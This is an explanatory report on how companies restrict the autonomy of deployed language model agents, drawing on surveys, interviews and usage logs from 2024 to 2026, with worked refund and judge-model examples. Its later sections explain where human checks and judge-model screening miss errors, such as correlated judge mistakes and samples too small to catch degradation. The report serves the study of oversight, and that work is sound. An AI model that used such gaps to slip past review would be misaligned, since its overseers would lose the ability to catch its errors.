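# How companies limit the autonomy of language model agents in production: the evidence from 2024 to 2026

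## What it means to limit an agent's autonomy, and how it is measured

A language model agent is a software system in which a large language model can act as well as write. It acts by calling other programs, known as tools, such as a database search, a web browser, a terminal or a payment system. Companies run agents to answer customers, trace faults in computer systems, migrate old code and prepare insurance paperwork. Most of these agents have little freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey and interviews, conducted between April and November 2025, with people who build agents. In the survey, 68% of the deployed systems could run for at most ten steps before a user had to intervene. A step is a single action, such as a model call or a tool call.

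Limiting an agent's autonomy means reducing how much it does without a person. Companies do this in several ways and can use one without the others, so a figure about one kind of limit is weak evidence about the rest. A company may limit an agent because the model makes too many mistakes, because the company has no good way to test or contain the system, because it is accountable for the results, or because the job doesn't require more autonomy.

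### A refund handled two ways

Suppose an online shop gets an email from a customer whose kettle arrived broken and who wants the money back.

In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the order of the steps and a model carries out some of them. The shop's code passes the email to a model, which sorts it as a refund request, a general question or a technical problem. For a refund request, the code fetches the order, checks that the purchase is less than 30 days old and cost less than $100, and calls the model again to draft a reply. If both checks pass, the code issues the refund. If either fails, the case goes into a queue for staff. The model never decides what happens next, and anyone reading the code can tell how many model calls a case will take.

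In an open agent loop, the shop gives the model the email, some instructions and a list of tools: order lookup, parcel tracking, refund and reply. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it stops or is stopped. Suppose the customer bought two kettles and wrote from an unfamiliar email address. The workflow sends the case to staff because nobody wrote a branch for it. The model in the loop can search by name, find both orders and send a reply asking which kettle broke, but it can also refund the wrong kettle, or both.

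The distinction between workflows and agents comes from *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 essay by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The essay lists sorting refund requests as an example of a workflow, but it also describes customer support, with refunds issued by the system, as a natural fit for more open-ended agents, so the same job can be built either way. Some designs fall between the two. For example, a central model may split a job into parts at run time and hand each part to another model call, so that code sets the overall structure and the model decides the parts. LangChain's *State of AI Agents* (2024), a survey by a company that makes software for building agents, likewise treats agency as a spectrum, based on how much the model decides which part of the program runs next.

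Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to start with the simplest system that could work. They say a single model call with some retrieved documents and examples is enough for many applications. They recommend workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable handling, and open loops for problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. Because open loops cost more, take longer and let errors compound, they also recommend sandbox testing (trials in a closed environment where mistakes do no harm) and stopping conditions such as a maximum number of iterations. The advice draws on work with "dozens of teams" but doesn't include counts of what succeeded or failed, so it is best read as an experienced vendor's recommendation at the end of 2024. It runs against the vendor's commercial interest, since simple systems make fewer paid model calls. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective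 AI Agents*, keeps the distinction between workflows and open loops.

### Five limits that people run together

The choice between a workflow and a loop settles only who fixes the order of the steps. A company that wants to restrain an agent has at least five things to decide:

1. Does code or the model fix the order of the steps?
2. How many steps can run before a person is involved?
3. Which tools does the agent have, and with what permissions? Reading a customer's record is one permission, changing it another.
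4. Which actions need approval, that is, a person's permission before they take effect?
5. Who reviews the result afterwards, if anyone?

A system can be tightly limited in one of these respects and loosely limited in another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is nearly the opposite in its default settings. The model decides what to do next and has powerful tools, but the user must approve each action (Anthropic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

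In one production case from the interviews by Pan and colleagues, an agent with read-only access diagnoses faults in live computer systems. It writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which an engineer carries out. Another team uses an agent to migrate code between versions of Spark, a data-processing system, and lets it explore without a set path. This was the only one of 20 cases with such freedom, and the agent has it only inside a sandbox, where automated checks must pass before any change goes further. The team lets the agent choose the order of its steps but restricts where they can have effects. Limits can substitute for each other in this way, so a team may loosen one limit because it has tightened another.

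Even careful work confuses the number of steps an agent takes with who decides their order. In their summary, Pan and colleagues cite the step figure as evidence that teams use static workflows. But a model that freely chooses its actions and stops after four is not following a static workflow, and some of the fixed pipelines in their interviews have more than 20 subtasks. Their separate finding that 16 of the 20 interviewed teams use structured workflows is better evidence of who decides the order.

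### Levels of autonomy, named by the user's role

A single scale is easier to use than five questions, and recent work on agents has adopted the one by Feng and colleagues. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user, and they name each of five levels after the user's remaining role. In the refund examples below, the user is a clerk at the shop.

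| Level | User's role | What the user can do | The refund at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and decides; the agent helps on request | The clerk handles the case and asks the agent to summarise the order history |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work, edits the plan, takes over at will | The agent traces the parcel while the clerk writes to the customer |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and corrections, but may have no way to take over | The agent runs the case and asks whether the shop would rather send a new kettle |
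| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves failures, signs off on consequential actions | The agent does everything, and the clerk confirms before money leaves |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent off | The agent pays, and the clerk can see that it did |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels to sort companies' internal agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's older ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The level names can mislead readers who compare scales. Feng's scheme has "collaborator" at level 2 and "consultant" at level 3, but a scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, puts them in the opposite order because its names describe the AI's role, while Feng's describe the person's.

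Feng and colleagues argue chiefly that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a strong agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. If they are right, a product with little autonomy may still use a strong model. The compendium reports that Morris and colleagues (2023) place the emphasis differently and expect higher levels of autonomy to become possible as AI systems become more capable. Both views can be true, because a model's capability limits how much autonomy a company can usefully grant, but the company can choose to grant less.

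The scale orders systems by the user's involvement and does not account for tools, so the calculator agent scores high. It also defines the user as whoever issues the request. When a customer writes to the shop's agent directly, the customer is the user, and the scale leaves out the clerk who approves the refund. One product may also cover several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave most of the products it rated a range.

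There is also no agreed way to measure the level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts test tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, evaluators add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it reaches that rate. The least help it needs to do so determines its level. This procedure measures how much help an agent needs rather than what a company permits, so an agent that passes every test alone would score level 5 even if its deployer makes a clerk approve each payment.

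### What each kind of evidence can show

Research on deployed agents relies on five kinds of evidence, and none of them covers all five limits.

Surveys can cover many companies, including ones that would never open their systems to outsiders, and can include questions about motives. Their weakness is the wording of the questions. In *Building effective agents*, a blog note on Anthropic's essay, Willison complains that most people who use the word "agent" assume that everyone shares their definition. Wording also limits what can be concluded from the 68% figure. Pan and colleagues asked how many steps or cycles "can execute autonomously until user input is required", so the answers are builders' estimates of a maximum and reveal little about a typical run. "User" covered employees, customers and other software, so a support agent that asks the customer for an order number after three steps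 would count as a short run, even though nobody is overseeing it.

The next question was about the cause, and respondents could pick the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning, preset limits, or "I do not know". Picking "preset limits" doesn't explain why the limits were set. The options also did not include regulation, the consequences of an error or a lack of tests, so the answers cannot show how often those reasons apply.

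Surveys of managers give less direct evidence of how agents are set up. Fortune (2025) reported a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, sponsored by the automation company Workato and by Amazon Web Services, which found that 6% of companies fully trust agents to run core business processes on their own. This figure measures attitudes, which can differ from the access agents have. A manager can distrust agents in general while an engineer at the same company gives one of them write access to the customer database.

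Interviews are better than questionnaires for learning why companies limit an agent's autonomy, because an interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each. Their outline included the ratio of automation to human involvement and whether it came about "by design or limitation". But they found the teams through their professional networks and industry events, companies chose whether to take part, and nobody audited the systems to see whether they worked as described. Pan and colleagues present their results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

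Usage logs record what agents and users did, on a larger scale than any survey can. Anthropic's February 2026 study used 998,481 tool calls made through its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, and sessions in Claude Code. The API data cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't reliably join separate calls into one run, so the data don't show how long runs lasted. Anthropic could see whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is a single product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. There it timed each turn, from when the agent starts work to when it next stops. Turn length is only an indirect measure of autonomy, because a faster model shortens the turn even when users trust it just as much.

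Logs also cover only what the provider can see. An agent that looks fully independent in the API data may hand its output to a reviewer whom Anthropic never sees. The opposite error also occurs. Manual checks showed that Claude, which did the classifying, sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. An advantage of logs is that a company can repeat the analysis as models change. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026.

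Workflow files are the best evidence on who fixes the order of the steps, because the order is written in them. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) analyses 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a platform on which each automation is a graph of connected boxes. A researcher can see from the file what triggers a workflow, which tools the model can call, what happens on failure and where the design includes a person, but not whether any company runs the workflow, how often, or whether someone reads its output. Feng and colleagues similarly object that judging autonomy by inspecting code takes little effort but misses how users and agents interact.

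Product documentation covers permissions and approval settings. Staufer and colleagues used public sources and developers' corrections to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 products as they stood at the end of 2025, but did not test how the products behaved. Where customers build their own agents on a platform, they assessed the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. Their data therefore describe what the products allow. For example, agents built in HubSpot Breeze ask for approval by default, but those triggered by a database change can run without it, and the documentation does not show how many customers have switched to running them without approval.

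Review after the fact is the hardest of the five limits to observe because it usually happens outside the agent's software. Researchers mostly have to rely on what the people who build and run the system tell them.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

According to the model explanation, companies limit autonomy because current models fail too often. If so, a company that switches to a better model and changes nothing else should soon allow longer runs or require fewer approvals. Trends across many users are a weaker test. Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code grew smoothly across model releases. If capability alone determined their length, it should have jumped at each release. But users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out the jumps.

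The tooling explanation is that companies limit agents because they lack tools around the model, such as tests, monitoring, sandboxes and permission systems. If so, companies should loosen the limits when they add those tools, even if the model stays the same. This fits the Spark migration team, which lets its agent act freely because it has a sandbox and automated checks. The clearest evidence would be a company that added a sandbox, kept the same model, and required fewer approvals the following month.

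Under the assurance explanation, the deployer must be able to show that the system behaves acceptably, however good its average performance. If this is right, limits should persist where errors have serious consequences or where someone must account for them, even after the model and the tools have improved. Within one company, the agent that drafts internal notes would be given more autonomy years before the agent that decides on claims. LangChain found in 2024 that firms with more than 2,000 employees relied heavily on read-only permissions, and linked these firms' concerns about safety to regulation and client data. This finding is consistent with the assurance explanation, although large firms may simply be slower to change.

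Finally, an agent may take few steps because the task is short, already has a fixed procedure, or must be done cheaply and fast. The agent then finishes well before any cap, so raising the cap changes nothing. A step count alone cannot distinguish this case from the others, because an agent that completes its work in four steps has the same count as one that a rule stops after four.

Some arithmetic shows how the explanations interact. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the share of errors that a person catches, and *c* the cost of having the person look. On cost alone, approval is worth having when

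*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If an agent is wrong 2% of the time and a clerk catches 90% of its errors at $1.50 per check, checking a $60 refund saves $1.08 on average. That is less than the check costs, so the shop should skip it. Checking a $4,000 claim saves $72. If a new model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, checking the claim still saves $18, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.04% before the check cost more than it saved. Better models lower the error rate, *p*. Better tools can lower the loss from an error, *L*, for instance by making an action reversible, or the cost of a check, *c*, by making the action quicker to check. The formula does not cover a regulator who wants a named person to be responsible for each decision.

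So the explanations can apply at the same time, even to one system. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs an agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. The agent goes through coverage lookup, medical necessity review and risk identification in a fixed order that reflects an existing business process, which fits the task explanation. The team also spent months collecting and labelling test data because no public data were available, and it learns of some mistakes only when money is lost or a patient's approval is late. A better model would make fewer of these mistakes, but the team would not find the remaining ones any sooner.

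## Practitioner and manager surveys, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 LangChain asked more than 1,300 professionals, from engineers to executives, what tool permissions their agents had. Very few let an agent read, write and delete freely. Most teams either gave their agents read-only tools or required a person's approval for more significant actions, such as writing and deleting. The largest firms leaned towards read-only access. LangChain's text gives no percentages for these answers.

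Read-only access and approval restrict an agent in different ways. If the online shop's refund agent has read-only tools, a clerk must issue every refund. If the agent has a refund tool that needs approval, the clerk only confirms, and the shop can later drop the approval for small sums without rebuilding anything. The LangChain result shows that people stayed in charge of changes, but not how much work the agents did before a person stepped in.

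LangChain also asked what most limited respondents in putting more agents into production. They named performance quality more than twice as often as concerns such as cost and safety. At firms with fewer than 100 employees, 45.8% named quality and 22.4% named cost. These answers don't clearly support the model explanation, because the question was about why companies don't have more agents, and a team that is unhappy with an agent's quality may shelve it rather than restrict it. Poor quality can also have causes other than the model. In written comments, many respondents said they lacked the knowledge and time to build and test agents well, which fits the tooling explanation.

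### LangChain's second survey

LangChain surveyed its audience again from 18 November to 2 December 2025 and received 1,340 responses. According to LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 57.3% of respondents had agents in production and another 30.4% were developing agents with concrete plans to deploy them.

More respondents monitored their agents than tested them. About 89% had some form of observability, meaning any way to see what an agent is doing, and 62% had tracing that let them inspect individual steps and tool calls. Only 52.4% ran offline evaluations on test sets, and 37.3% evaluated agents in live use. Among respondents with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation.

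Of the respondents who did evaluate, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used LLM-as-a-judge, in which a language model grades the output. Since 29.5% of all respondents did no evaluation, about 42% of the whole sample used human review. These reviewers grade outputs to measure quality, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent has to wait for approval before it acts.

Quality was again the top barrier to production, named by 32% of respondents, followed by slow responses at 20%. At firms with 2,000 or more employees, security ranked second at 24.9%. In written answers, respondents at organisations with more than 10,000 employees said hallucinations and inconsistent output were their biggest quality problem.

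The published results don't cover tool permissions, so the two surveys can't show whether teams loosened or tightened their agents' permissions between 2024 and the end of 2025.

The share of respondents with agents in production rose from 51% in 2024 to 57.3% in 2025. Part of the rise probably comes from a change in who answered. In 2024, 22% of respondents worked at firms with 100 to 2,000 employees, the group most likely to have agents in production (63%). In 2025, that group made up 33% of the sample. If each group had kept its 2024 rate, this shift alone would have added one or two percentage points, and the rest of the rise may be real growth.

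The evaluation figures also rose, from 39.8% to 52.4% for offline tests and from 32.5% to 37.3% for online ones. This comparison is weaker because the 2024 report presents testing as one of several controls on agents, while the 2025 report treats evaluation as a separate subject, and people may tick more boxes when asked about something directly. The figures on uses aren't comparable because the question changed. In 2024 LangChain asked which tasks agents were best suited to perform, and 45.8% chose customer service. In 2025 it asked for a single primary use, and 26.5% did.

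Both samples consist largely of people who already work with agents. Technology firms employed 60% of respondents in 2024 and 63% in 2025, and about half of each sample worked at firms with fewer than 100 employees. When LangChain asked in 2025 which agents people used most day to day, custom agents built on its own software were the third most common kind of answer. The company also sells LangSmith, a product for observing and evaluating agents, so its audience probably includes more people who trace their agents than the industry as a whole. Several respondents may also have described the same company. The caution about permissions is harder to attribute to the sample, because small technology firms are probably not the strictest companies.

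### Why "in production" means anything from 2% to 57%

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), which proposes a way to test whether agents' records are good enough for an investigator, collects five figures for agents in production: 57.3% from LangChain, 24% from the research firm Forrester, 11% from Deloitte, 5% from MIT's Project NANDA and 2% from Capgemini. It attributes the spread to the threshold that each survey used, but doesn't state the thresholds behind the Forrester, Deloitte and MIT figures, so those three are poor evidence of how many companies run agents. The MIT figure may also describe generative AI in general, since the report it comes from is called *The GenAI Divide*.

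The Capgemini figure is easier to interpret. Capgemini Research Institute's *Rise of agentic AI* (2025) draws on a survey of 1,500 leaders in 14 countries. According to Capgemini's summary, 2% of organisations had deployed agents at scale and another 12% at partial scale, for a total of 14%, while 23% had launched pilots and 61% were exploring deployment. According to Capgemini's *Trust and human-AI collaboration set to define the next era*, the survey took place in April 2025 and covered only organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that had already started to explore agents. The share would be lower among all companies of that size.

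The remaining gap between Capgemini's 14% and LangChain's 57.3% likely comes from the surveys' different thresholds and respondents. LangChain counts a company with one live support agent as having agents in production. Capgemini asked directors and more senior executives how far deployment had spread across their organisations, and they might well call the same agent a pilot. Company size doesn't explain the gap, because LangChain's respondents at organisations with more than 10,000 employees reported agents in production more often (67%) than those at firms with fewer than 100 (50%).

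Other surveys used different thresholds. *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports on the Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 leaders described earlier. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* covers more than 500 technical leaders in the United States. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, also ran a survey in 2026.

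| Survey | When | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Nov–Dec 2025 | Any agents in production | 57.3% |
| Anthropic | Late 2025 | Agents used for multi-stage workflows | 57% |
| Dynatrace | 2026 | Agents in production in select departments | 44% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026 | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% of firms with revenue of $1 billion or more; 22% of smaller ones |
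| Capgemini | April 2025 | Agents deployed at scale or partial scale | 14% |
| Lichtenberg | July 2025 | Agentic AI "fully deployed" | 9% |
| Capgemini | April 2025 | Agents deployed at scale | 2% |

The McKinsey survey shows the clearest trend because it reports the same measure for two years. The share of large firms scaling agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, while the share of smaller firms doing so stayed at 22%. LangChain found in 2024 that large firms were the most cautious about permissions, but a company can expand its use of agents and remain cautious by giving each agent narrow permissions.

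None of these thresholds measures autonomy, since a company could meet any of them with systems that a person checks at every stage. McKinsey defines agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", but the owner of a system with that capability may still require approval for each step. Gartner (2025) asked about full autonomy separately. Although 75% of its respondents were piloting, deploying or had already deployed some form of agent, only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. Executives surveyed by Capgemini put only 15% of business processes at semi-autonomous to fully autonomous levels and expected a quarter by 2028, according to ITPro's *IT leaders don’t trust AI agents yet*.

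### What managers said they trusted agents to do in 2025

In the Harvard Business Review survey, 43% of leaders trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks. Another 39% limited them to supervised use or noncore processes, and 6% fully trusted them to run core processes from end to end. *‘But is that real work?’* (Kulp, 2025) reports that 8% of the leaders did not trust agents with business operations at all.

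The 39% answer combines a limit on how an agent works with a limit on where it works. A bank that lets an agent assess loans under close supervision could choose it, and so could one that lets an agent book meeting rooms unsupervised. The 43% answer is also ambiguous. A manager might keep agents to routine tasks out of distrust, or because agents are worth using for those tasks. The second reason would fit the task explanation.

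Asked about barriers to wider use, 31% of these leaders named cybersecurity and privacy, 23% named output quality, and 22% named business processes that weren't ready. LangChain's respondents put quality first. Respondents' jobs probably explain part of the difference, since engineers see an agent's wrong answers every day and executives are held responsible for data leaks. Only 12% of the leaders said that risk and governance controls were fully in place, and 20% said that their technology infrastructure was fully ready for agents in core processes.

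Kulp points out that Workato, one of the survey's sponsors, has an interest in presenting orchestration (the coordination of specialised agents) as a remedy for such problems. This is some reason to discount the readiness figures, because they describe a need that Workato's products would meet.

Trust also depends on the job. In the Anthropic survey, 42% of organisations trusted coding agents to lead development work with human oversight. Developers can test code before they release it, which isn't true of a payment or an email to a customer. "With human oversight" could mean that a person approves each change or that someone reads the finished code once a week.

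### Surveys that asked about approval in 2026

Several surveys in 2026 included direct questions about what agents may do without a person's permission. In late April, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals. According to its *Agents on a leash* (2026), 60% blocked agents from making unapproved system changes, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The 60% is presumably a share of agent users only, since just 59% of respondents used agents at work.

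Stack Overflow (2026) invited readers to fill in a survey about agents in the workplace, which probably attracted people interested in the subject. This probably inflated the growth in use, which Stack Overflow measured against 31% in its general developer survey of 2025. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% to 47%, and the share for security fell from 56% to 44%, but the same problem affects these comparisons. If these falls are real, developers worried less about agents than a year before, though most still refused them full autonomy.

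Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (October 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom reported that AI now decides and acts alone in cases where a person would have had to approve a year earlier. This is the most direct evidence in these surveys that companies are loosening limits on AI, but it relies on respondents' memory of the previous year, and a single such action is enough for a yes. A company that now lets an agent close duplicate support tickets without asking would count toward the 70%, even if the agent still needs permission to access the customer database. The finding is therefore compatible with Stack Overflow's 60%.

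For riskier work, roughly three in ten organisations in the October survey would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment without anyone checking. Although 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Similarly, 89% of LangChain's respondents in 2025 had some observability, but only 62% had detailed tracing.

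The October survey also asked respondents for their two main controls on AI. An explicit definition of what an agent may do ranked last, chosen by a quarter of respondents. Guardrails, which are instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, ranked near the top, along with outside containment and human oversight. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says explicit definitions rank low because it is hard to know in advance what a new agent will need, and companies that plan to restrict it once they understand it better rarely do. If he is right, some agents have broad permissions because nobody wrote narrower ones, rather than because their owners decided to trust them.

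VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked companies that deploy autonomous agents whether they let certain changes to live software go through on automated test results alone, without human review, or were building systems to permit this within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 75% answered yes in July 2026 and 56% in August. Companies can revise plans quickly, but a 19-point fall in one month is large enough that a change in who responded may account for much of it. Both figures also include companies that were still building these systems, so the share that already allowed such changes could be much smaller.

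Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers. In it, 59% said their conversational AI and virtual agents could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. The figure was 56% for predictive analytics and 56% for robotic process automation, which usually means software that follows a script. The similar figures suggest that the question was too general and that respondents were describing automation of any kind. Acting "within defined rules" also fits a workflow whose code limits what the model can do, so the 59% doesn't show that most companies let open agent loops run unsupervised.

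The accounting and consulting firm EY, working with Oxford Economics, asked 1,754 senior business and government leaders which powers their organisations give agents. *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (EY, December 2026) reports that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, while 21% let them initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. Agent reliability or judgment was among the top three barriers to deployment for 55% of respondents.

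EY's results also bear on the tooling explanation, since organisations that reported better oversight of their agents trusted them more. Only 6% of organisations, or about 105, reported that they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Of these, 54% trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. Across both groups, this works out to about 34% who trusted agents with transactions, but only 21% let agents initiate them, so some leaders trusted agents to do more than their organisations allowed.

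The gap between the two groups fits the tooling explanation, but EY notes that the findings show correlation, not causation. The influence could run the other way, since a company that already plans to give its agents more freedom has a stronger reason to pay for monitoring and recovery. Even in the well-equipped group, close to half did not trust agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval.

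## Why deployed agents are still checked by people

Human review remains the most common check on the output of deployed agents. In 2025, Pan and colleagues asked builders which methods made them confident that their systems consistently produced good output. Of the 31 who answered for a deployed agent, 74% chose manual methods, 52% chose model-based methods such as LLM-as-a-judge, 42% chose rules such as syntax checks, and 39% chose checks against outside sources. Respondents to LangChain's 2025 survey also used human review somewhat more often than LLM-as-a-judge.

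### What the 74% figure measures

Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but they can't tell this from their question, because respondents could choose every method they used and weren't asked which mattered most. A team that runs thousands of automatic tests and has an expert read a few answers each month would count toward the 74%.

The manual category was also broad, covering expert review, citation checks by hand, ratings from a crowd of reviewers, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Teams can do red teaming before release, when it doesn't delay a live agent, so the 74% mixes evaluation with the review and approval of live work.

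Of the 31 respondents, 23 used manual methods and 16 used model-based ones. Twelve used both, 11 used manual methods without model-based ones, and four did the reverse. About 12 would have used both even if the two choices were unrelated, so the overlap does little to support Pan and colleagues' interpretation that teams build automated checks around human judgment.

The sample was also small. The question was in an optional second part of the questionnaire, which most respondents with deployed agents did not answer. The sample was not random, and even if it had been, 23 out of 31 would be compatible with a true share from about 57% to 86%.

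The interviews are better evidence that teams rely on people. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known correct answers). They compared versions of the agent on live users, collected feedback and watched how the system behaved in production. One company used no automated evaluation and had experts tune the agent by hand for each client.

Human checking also adds little work for some of these teams. Their agents mostly assist nurses, engineers and other experts, who would have to read the output anyway before acting on it. In 15 of the 20 cases the agent did not have to respond in real time, and seven of those involved human review with relaxed timing. A voice agent on a phone call, by contrast, can't pause while an expert reads its next sentence. This part of the pattern fits the task explanation, because people check the work where the job already includes review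 or leaves time for it.

### How a judge model sends work to experts

Seven of the 20 interviewed teams had a judge model grade live output, and all seven also used human review. The agent described earlier that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers and an assistant for cloud engineers and business staff both combine the two methods. A judge model scores each final answer. The system automatically accepts answers that score above a threshold chosen by the team and sends those below it to an expert. Experts also check a fixed share of the high-scoring answers, for instance 5%, and the developers use what they learn to revise the agent's instructions.

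Suppose the online shop adopted this design for its refund agent (the numbers here are invented). Each day the agent proposes 1,000 refunds of $60 each, and 60 of them are wrong. The judge model sends 200 to clerks, including 45 of the wrong ones. The other 800 go through, including the remaining 15 wrong ones, and clerks check 5% of those 800, or 40. The clerks therefore check 240 refunds a day instead of 1,000.

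Suppose again that a clerk catches 90% of errors and a check costs $1.50. If 6% of refunds are wrong, the earlier formula for when a check is worth its cost gives an average saving of $3.24 per check, so without the judge the shop should check every refund. With the judge, a check on a low-scoring refund saves about $12, while a check on a high-scoring one saves about $1, which is less than it costs. The shop can therefore stop checking most high-scoring refunds, even though the agent hasn't improved.

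The 5% sample is used to measure how many wrong refunds get past the judge. It catches almost none of them, since on an average day it contains fewer than one of the 15. After 20 days the clerks have sampled 800 high-scoring refunds and found about 15 errors, which puts the error rate among these refunds at roughly 1% to 3%. If a new model doubled the number of errors that got past the judge, the clerks could easily need weeks to notice, because they would find one or two a day in their sample instead of one or none. A shop that wanted to know sooner would have to check a much larger sample after every change.

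The sample matters most when the judge and the agent make the same mistakes. If both models misread a clause in the returns policy, the judge gives the wrong refunds high scores, and no clerk sees them unless they are in the 5% sample. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Results-Actionability Gap* that judge models can have systematic biases and that somebody has to validate the judge.

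In such a design, the threshold largely determines how much the agent does alone. The invented shop would truthfully report in a survey that people check its agent, although 76% of the refunds would never reach a clerk. It could also lower the threshold next month, giving the agent more freedom, and still give the same answer.

Expert checks can also reduce the need for later checks. The five interviewed teams with benchmarks had built them in nearly the same way, in fields as different as human resources and cloud infrastructure. They began with a small set of questions and approved answers, collected what users did and said, and had experts examine those cases and add to the set. Some of the human checking in 2025 therefore went into building tests that teams didn't yet have.

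### The causes that teams give

Several of the difficulties that teams described to Pan and colleagues fit the tooling explanation. One is the effort of writing test cases, for instance in regulated fields that lack public data. One team took months to create its first 40 or so scenarios, each with an environment, a problem and a solution, and another six months to reach roughly 100. A ready-made test set would have spared them this work, whatever model they used.

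Work for individual clients raises a similar problem. A team that builds voice agents found the core features easy to test, but most of its engineering went into each client's own tools, products and local ways of speaking, and building a benchmark for every client was impractical. The tooling explanation fits this case because better tools for generating tests would help. The task explanation also fits, because a test suite for one client may cost more than it saves, and it can be cheaper to have the client's staff point out what is wrong.

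Three teams struggled to fit their agents into the automated pipelines that test ordinary software before release. Such tests usually require the same input to give the same output, but an agent may word a correct answer differently each time or take a different route to it. The teams had tests from the systems their agents replaced, but had found no effective way to adapt them. Both the model and tooling explanations apply here, because a more consistent model would reduce the difficulty, and so would tests that accepted correct answers in different forms.

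Delayed feedback is harder to remove. When an agent migrates code, a compiler and tests soon show whether the result works. The insurance team has no such check and learns of some mistakes only after they have done harm. This fits the assurance explanation best, because the team lacks evidence that an answer is right at the time the agent gives it. Having an expert read the case beforehand is a substitute for that evidence.

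Switching to a newer model can also break a team's instructions, surrounding code and even tests, because they were tuned to the behavior of a particular model. One team kept older models running alongside new ones for this reason. The tooling explanation fits this problem better than the model explanation does, since a new model may be better on average and still fail where the old one worked, and a quick and thorough set of tests would show what had broken. The problem also complicates the prediction that a company will loosen its limits soon after it gets a better model, because it may be sensible to check more for the first few weeks.

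Van der Maden and colleagues doubt that human checking will fade as tools improve. Between February and May 2025 they interviewed 19 practitioners who built products on language models, though not all of the products were agents. Many relied on "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and judges whether the answers seem right. Earlier research had expected such manual testing to end once better metrics arrived, but van der Maden and colleagues argue that it is a necessary adaptation to systems whose output varies and whose quality depends on context.

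Their main finding is that practitioners collected evaluation results but couldn't use them to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the retrieved documents or the model itself. A score of 80% means that one answer in five is bad, but someone still has to read the bad answers to find out why.

Older studies show that reliance on people is not new. Zhou and colleagues, who studied text-generating systems before the current generation of language models, found that 71% of practitioners trusted manual inspection over automated methods, although most of that sample were academics. In a later study of teams at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort. These figures show that the practice has lasted, but not whether it is necessary. Only 36.3% of the Microsoft teams had proper evaluation mechanisms, and van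 der Maden and colleagues deliberately sought out people without dedicated support for evaluation. Researchers would have to study teams with good evaluation tools to find out whether those tools would replace manual checks.

### Why builders ranked reliability above compliance

Pan and colleagues also had respondents rank five categories of concern. Among 29 respondents with deployed agents, 11 (38%) ranked core technical performance first, five (17%) compliance and user trust, and one (3%) transparency and governance. The other 12 ranked either data and model integrity or system integration and validation first.

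Only six of 29 builders put compliance or governance first, but this is not clear evidence against the assurance explanation, that companies keep people in charge mainly because they have to answer for the results. The categories don't match the explanations. Core technical performance covered reliability, but also speed, computing resources and the capacity to serve more users. Much of what a company needs for assurance was in the other categories: testing under system integration, records for audits under data integrity, accountability under governance, and regulation under compliance. A respondent whose regulator demanded proof of consistent behaviour could reasonably have put any of the five first.

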